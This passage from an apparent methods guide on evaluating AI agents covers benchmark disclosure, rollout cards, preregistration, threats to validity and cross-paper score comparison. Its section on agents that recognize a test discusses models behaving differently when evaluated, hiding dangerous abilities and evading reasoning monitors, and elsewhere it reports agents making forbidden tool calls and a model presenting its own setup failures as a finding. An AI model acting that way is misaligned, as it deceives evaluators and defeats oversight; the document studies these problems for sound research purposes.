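| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models on the tasks. AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by type, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20.

A single auditor scored each paper once, and according to the audit, another scorer might change two or three scores. Changing three agent scores by half a point would move their mean by only about 0.04, so the low level of disclosure does not depend on a few borderline scores. The comparison with static benchmarks is less secure. One static paper received full marks for cost because it reported its training compute, but SWE-bench reported training time and received no marks. Scoring the static paper like SWE-bench would lower the static mean from 0.66 to 0.59.

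The sample is also small and covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later papers that report results on them. Some of the agent papers predate the harnesses people now use with those benchmarks.

The auditor found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that harnesses should record this information automatically. The published materials include patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source harnesses write the settings to a file at the end of each run. Recording them automatically seems more promising than asking authors to remember them months later.

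### Rollout cards

A settings file describes how a run took place but does not preserve what happened in it. Masters and colleagues propose publishing *rollout cards*, where "rollout" is another word for a run. A card has four parts:

- the record of each run, including actions, results, files, timing and failures
- the rules that turn those records into a score, with their versions
- a "drops manifest", which lists the data that each score leaves out
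- the limits on release, such as redactions or licences

In the example study, the manifest would list the 54 runs that ended because of infrastructure failures. A reader who disagreed with the rule for handling timeouts could change it and recalculate the scores.

Masters and colleagues tested the idea by rescoring publicly available saved outputs under different existing rules, and scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. The largest change came from MLE-bench, where 34.2% of submissions beat the median human competitor and 13.3% would have won a gold medal. These are different achievements, so this case mostly shows that a "pass rate" needs a definition. The result on τ-bench is more worrying. Grading the same trajectories by the final database or by the agent's tool calls changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval, scores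 differed by at most 0.6 points.

Researchers can also use saved records to investigate questions outside the original study. In one safety benchmark, 4,855 responses contained no harmful text, but in 1,002 of them (20.6%) the agent had still made a forbidden tool call. Masters and colleagues could count these cases because the released file covered both text and tool calls. They looked for other public releases to reanalyse and found that most preserved only final outputs.

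The cards do not stop a researcher from choosing a flattering metric or redacting inconvenient records. They make such choices easier to see.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Complete records of the runs are not enough if the tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, demands "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should include how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's builders did about leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should show a second score for that part.

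OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had saved results could calculate scores on the sound tasks alone.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose how it had chosen or checked the tasks. A company could keep such tasks secret and still publish how many it reviewed, what share it found faulty and its grading rules.

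### Reasons to withhold information

*Privacy* is a problem when trajectories contain personal data or a company's code. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to anonymize names, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark the changes. If that is not enough, publishing representative examples is better than publishing nothing. Rollout cards allow redacted records and full records that only approved readers can see.

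*Contamination* is harder to avoid because a successful trajectory usually contains a solution. Publishing thousands of trajectories can spoil a benchmark with private tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its archives and publishes a script that decrypts them. This keeps readable solutions out of ordinary web crawls, but a developer can still run the script. For private tasks, a researcher can publish the verdict and cost of every run, give the trajectories to an independent auditor, and release everything when the benchmark is retired. Publishing the example study's trajectories adds little risk because the repairs are already public in the projects' repositories.

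*Trade secrecy* mostly concerns prompts, harnesses and internal code. The disclosure scheme of Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accepts a hash of the system prompt, a short code calculated from its text. Readers can use the hash to check whether two studies used the same prompt without seeing it, but they cannot judge from the hash whether the prompt was fair. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to accept studies of secret products, to give them less weight the less others can inspect, and to insist on full disclosure of the instruments used to measure the products. Hidden tests are a difficult case, because they are measuring instruments that lose their value once public.

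Full trajectories can also be too large to publish. Li and Storhaug suggest that researchers who can't publish them release summaries written by a language model. In a demonstration, they compared summaries of ten failed runs by an agent using a Qwen model with summaries of two other models' runs on the same cases. The resulting analysis listed checking basic facts first as a strength of Llama, one of the other two models. But Qwen was bound to look bad because the comparison used only cases it had failed. Summaries may help readers decide which runs to inspect, but readers can't regrade a run from its summary.

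### Registering the plan beforehand

A complete record of the published runs still leaves out what the researcher tried before them. *Preregistration* means depositing a dated copy of the hypothesis, methods and analysis plan in a public archive before collecting the data. In a *registered report*, reviewers also assess the plan before data collection. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the two stages of a registered report, in which authors first submit the protocol and then report how they carried it out.

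In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that these experiments need preregistration more than most, because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. To illustrate, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in details such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. In some versions the language models showed strong anchoring, in others they showed none, and in others their estimates moved away from the number.

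That experiment concerned behaviour, and Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed because their tasks and metrics are fixed. Comparisons of agents fall somewhere between the two. The example study has fixed tests, but how lost runs are treated could by itself change the gap from 3.0 to 5.1 points.

Vaccaro's template asks for:

- the exact model version, access date and parameters
- the full text of the prompts
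- the number of prompts and models tried in pilots
- the rules for refusals, malformed answers and exclusions
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule
- which analyses are confirmatory and which exploratory

For the example study, the main entry would be the difference in success rate between the team and the single agent with three attempts, and the 5-point threshold for the team's extra cost over a single attempt.

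A plan is particularly useful if the model changes during the study. Suppose the provider updates it after six of the ten repetitions, and the team leads a single attempt by 5.5 points in the first six and by 1.75 in the last four (invented numbers). Over all ten, the lead is 4.0 points, which is below the team's 5-point threshold. Using only the first six would put the lead above the threshold, and starting again with the new version would probably put it well below. A researcher could defend any of these choices, so the researcher has to make the choice in the plan, before anyone knows the scores. The plan could be to stop when the version changes, analyse only complete repetitions from the old version if there are at least five, and otherwise start again. It could also include a few fixed tasks to run every day, to help detect changes the provider doesn't announce.

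Some researchers change the system they are testing during the study. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which evaluates a content-writing system, fixed its dataset, grader and stopping rules in advance, limited the number of system changes and kept all failed attempts. Under its rules, researchers who had seen the dataset could not tune a later version on it and then present it as fresh evidence. Under a similar rule, the researcher in the example study could add a newly released model if they labelled the result exploratory or registered a new test on unseen bugs.

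*Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers associated registration with more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. AI conferences and journals did not require it at the time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, records whether a public plan existed before the developers built the evaluation, so readers can at least see when there was none.

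In psychology and related fields, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Registration may reduce selective reporting, but researchers may also preregister different kinds of studies from those they leave unregistered. A researcher can easily run a whole agent experiment privately and register the plan afterwards. The template's question about pilots reveals this only if the researcher answers honestly. Publishing the provider's dated usage records would make earlier runs harder to hide.

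## Judging threats to validity and how far a result carries

A reader who has the complete records of the example study still needs to know how wrong the 4-point gap might be, and whether it would appear with other bugs, models or users. Software engineering papers usually discuss this under the heading "threats to validity". Robillard (2015) found a section with such a title in 54 of the 95 technical papers at ICSE 2014, one of the field's leading conferences.

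### How researchers write about threats

Many threats-to-validity sections tell readers little. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to validity in software engineering research*, object that researchers often work through a checklist of possible threats without relating them to their own study. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, examined 83 journal articles on human-centric experiments from 2015 to 2019. They divided the passages on construct validity into segments and found that three-fifths of the segments were about something else. Leaving out how a threat affects the result is worse than mislabeling the threat. A wrong label does little harm if the explanation is clear, and the threat itself was clear in more than four-fifths of the segments.

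*Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) advises authors to discuss both the threats they dealt with and those that remain, including how likely the remaining ones are to matter. It also separates threats from limitations, which are usually deliberate restrictions of a study's scope. For example, including only Python projects is a limitation, while weak tests are a threat. *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (2024) asks authors to support threats with evidence whenever possible, but concedes that some researchers may prefer to use the section for speculation. Speculation can also be useful if authors label it.

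Robillard suggests discussing the consequences of each design decision where the paper describes it, and sees no need to collect all the threats in one place. This approach suits agent studies, which involve many such decisions. A closing section can then focus on the remaining threats.

### Mechanism, direction, size and remedy

For each threat, readers need to know how it would distort the result, in which direction and by how much, what the researcher did about it, and what remains. A stock sentence for the example study would be:

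> The tests may not detect every incorrect patch, which is a threat to construct validity.

This is true of almost any study that grades code with tests. A useful version, with invented numbers, is:

Weak tests may favour the team. The hidden tests mostly cover ordinary inputs, and the team's reviewer already sends back patches that fail on those, so the tests may miss more of the team's remaining errors. Two developers who did not know which system had written a patch checked 100 passing patches from each. They rejected 10 of the single agent's and 14 of the team's. Correcting for these rejections lowers the success rate to 54% for the single agent and 55% for the team, which reduces the team's lead from 4 points to 1. The check has a margin of error of about 6 points, so weak tests may explain the whole lead. Nobody checked the patches that failed the tests.

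Readers of the second version learn not to rely on the 4-point gap, and other researchers learn that checking more patches would be worthwhile.

The direction of a threat matters because some threats make the claimed effect look smaller than it is. If a tight memory limit mostly hurt the team, its true lead would be larger than the measured one, and a skeptical reader would have less reason to doubt the claim.

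When the size of a bias is unknown, the researcher can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For example, if 10% of the single agent's passes are wrong, the team's lead disappears when 15.6% of the team's passes are wrong, since 64 × (1 − 0.156) = 54. Readers can then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

### Threats that come with language models

*Breaking the Silence* (Sallou, Durieux and Panichella, 2023) opened the discussion of how language models threaten the validity of software engineering research. It names three threats: closed models that change unpredictably, test data that leaks into training, and results that others can't reproduce. Baltes and colleagues built on this paper.

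Sallou and colleagues demonstrated their remedies by having ChatGPT-3.5 write tests for two faulty Java methods from Defects4J, a well-known bug collection. They repeated each request ten times. On average, the tests covered about 70% of the branches (alternative paths) in each method, but the middle half of the results spanned 27.5 percentage points for one method and 20 for the other.

They then checked for memorization by removing the methods' documentation and renaming the methods and their inputs, which leaves the code's behaviour unchanged. Coverage did not change significantly for one method, but for the other, ChatGPT no longer produced any tests that compiled. It may have relied on its memory of the original, but the new name for the method `reciprocal` was `complementary`, which means something else, so ChatGPT also had less accurate information to work with. A researcher could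 separate the two explanations by making the same kinds of change to code written after the model's training data ends, where memory can't explain a drop in performance.

### Other tasks, models, languages, users and dates

A result carries over to a new setting if its causes work the same way there. Sometimes a researcher can estimate the result for a different mix of tasks. Suppose that half of the 200 bugs in the example study require changes to one file and half to several, and that the team leads by 2 points on the first kind and 6 on the second (invented numbers). At a company where 80% of bugs involve one file, the expected lead is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 points. This estimate assumes that the company's bugs of each kind resemble those in the study, and it doesn't cover kinds of bug that the study left out.

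An average over many tasks can hide opposite results on some of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index for software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164. A software company that relied on the overall index would choose the weaker model for its purpose.

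The benefit of teamwork can also depend on the model, as Zeng and colleagues found with two versions of Gemini 2.5. Repeating the example study with one stronger and one weaker model could quickly refute a general rule about teamwork, though consistent results across so few models would not establish one.

The researcher can only speculate about other programming languages. A Java compiler reports many errors before the program runs, so a single agent gets some of the feedback that a reviewer would otherwise provide. The team's lead might therefore be smaller in Java than in Python.

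*Users* may also reduce the team's advantage over a single agent. The agents in the study receive a bug report and work without human help, whereas a developer who watches a single agent and corrects it along the way does part of the reviewer's job.

Results also go out of date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Because the game is nearly a decade old, Epoch's researchers also tested the models on a 2026 sequel, which the models know less about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. These figures suggest that Astra's skill in the original isn't only memory, but they don't show that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

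In the example study, a stronger model would raise both success rates. It might also shrink the gap between them, because it would leave fewer mistakes for the reviewer to catch.

### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and compared the results with benchmark results (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

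The first round of this test, in October, had eleven tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt per task without human help. The score is the share of rubric items satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the job is automated. The models may have satisfied the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if it had come from an employee.

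The November result is good evidence that equal index scores don't guarantee equally useful work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 works better in general. With eleven tasks, if the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed value), the margin of error is 2.228 × 25/√11 = 16.8 points, so a 17-point difference is barely significant.

Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Both rankings can be right because the two organizations tested different work.

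Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, this selection will partly explain why no model meets the standard, and the scores will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### Two research questions and expert judges

Some abilities are so expensive to test that a study can include only a few cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

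The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been too harsh. Any such bias probably did not change the verdicts, because both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance either. Kirgis and colleagues note that the program might reject everything, so its agreement with the judges provides limited support.

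They also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. As a partial safeguard, they collected predictions from twelve co-authors before sharing any results. The median prediction was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of eleven respondents expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen.

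Two cases are nearly useless for estimating a success rate. Even if the two questions were a random sample, an agent that succeeds on 78% of such questions would fail both about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The title of the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), is therefore broader than the evidence supports, although the text calls the findings tentative.

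A few cases can still show that something is possible. The two agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. A few cases can also test explanations for a failure. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a lack of money for those calls probably does not explain the poor papers.

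Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw many of the same failings, which makes it less likely that a fault in the first harness caused them. If the second agent had succeeded, they could not have told whether the model or the harness made the difference, because both had changed.

The results apply to models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. But in October, Hong and colleagues observed a similar lapse of judgement in GPT-6 Astra. In a pilot experiment, it set a token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. This supports the diagnosis more than rerunning the original experiment would, because the evidence comes from a different design and a newer model.

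### Agents that recognize a test

Agents may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. They may follow rules more carefully or look for what the grader rewards, so the score overstates how well they do in ordinary use. They may also hold back, for example to hide a dangerous ability, which makes the score too low.

Let u be the success rate in ordinary use, r the share of test runs in which the agent recognizes the test, and δ the change in its success rate when it does. The measured rate is then

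measured rate = u + r · δ

In the example study, suppose that recognizing the test raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The team recognizes the test in 50% of runs, because three roles discuss each task, and the single agent does so in 30% (invented numbers). Recognition then raises the team's score by 5 points and the single agent's by 3. That 2-point difference accounts for half of the 4-point gap between them.

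The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting the trajectories that mention a test is therefore likely to underestimate r.

Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't is also a poor way to measure δ, because hard tasks may lead to longer reasoning and so to more mentions. It is better to run the same tasks with and without an obvious test cue, assigned at random. The token-budget experiment by Nabi and colleagues came close to this by accident, because its placebo sentence mentioned an automated evaluation. The agent's success rate was 7 points higher with that sentence than with no added text. The sentence may have helped for some other reason, but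 the difference is large enough to justify a proper test.

Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated and what the criteria were. They argue that hiding a test from capable models is becoming infeasible, and that clear criteria help agents show what they can do. Disclosure puts all the systems in the same position, but the result then describes how they behave when told they are being tested. To learn about ordinary use, the researcher in the example study could ask several projects to assign each new bug report at random to one of the two systems, and could then count the repairs that maintainers accept.

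### Comparing numbers from different papers

A reader who finds 64% in one paper and 60% in another needs to check at least five things before treating the difference as an improvement:

| Must match | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Task subset | OpenAI once reported results on 477 of 500 tasks, and the missing 23 could change the score by up to 4.6 points |
| Grader version | Revised criteria moved models' scores on τ²-bench's airline tasks by −7 to +2.5 points |
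| Harness | MiniMax M3 solved 63% of tasks in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI |
| Budget | Codex led Terminus-2 by about 20 points until both had much more time |
| Date | GPT-6 Astra's index score is 166 in one Epoch publication and 169 in another |

The last row shows how easily combining scores from different publications can mislead. Lee reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart report 169 and 166. Astra leads in both publications, but a reader who compared Lee's score for Astra with Mantell and Stewart's score for Fable would see a tie.

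If the conditions differ, it is best to rerun the older system under the new conditions. When that is impossible, a third system that appears in both papers can serve as a rough link. Fable's score is 2 points higher in the second paper, so adding 2 points to Astra's older score gives an estimate of 168 for its newer one, close to the actual 169. This method assumes that the change in conditions affects all systems equally, which is often false when the harness or budget changes. Without a rerun or a link, the reader should treat the two scores as results of separate experiments.

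### Judging a published claim

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports new results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent reached 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 now reaches 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Center concludes that the automation rate is "rapidly increasing".

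Chance does not explain the rise. The benchmark has 240 projects, so the best agent's successes rose from 6 to 38. Even in the least favourable case, where the old and new best agents succeeded on entirely different projects, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about one in a million. The order of the new models is less certain. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which cannot be significant at the 5% level however much their successes overlap.

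More lenient grading probably doesn't explain the whole rise either. The evaluators would have had to accept 32 of the 234 projects that the first agent failed, even though the work was no better. They could check for a smaller shift in grading by regrading some of the old work, mixed in with the new.

The cause of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is harder to establish, because the Center paired the newer models with a stronger harness. Running the earlier model in the new harness would show how much of the gain came from the harness.

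The benchmark also counts each project equally, regardless of the hours or wages involved. A rate of 15.8% on these 240 projects does not mean that AI can do 15.8% of freelance work, let alone of all digital labour. Estimating even the freelance share would require a random sample of the market, weighted by the time or money spent on each kind of project.

The results still support the conclusion that the best tested combination of model and harness now completes about six times as many of these projects to a professional standard as the best combination did when the benchmark was released.
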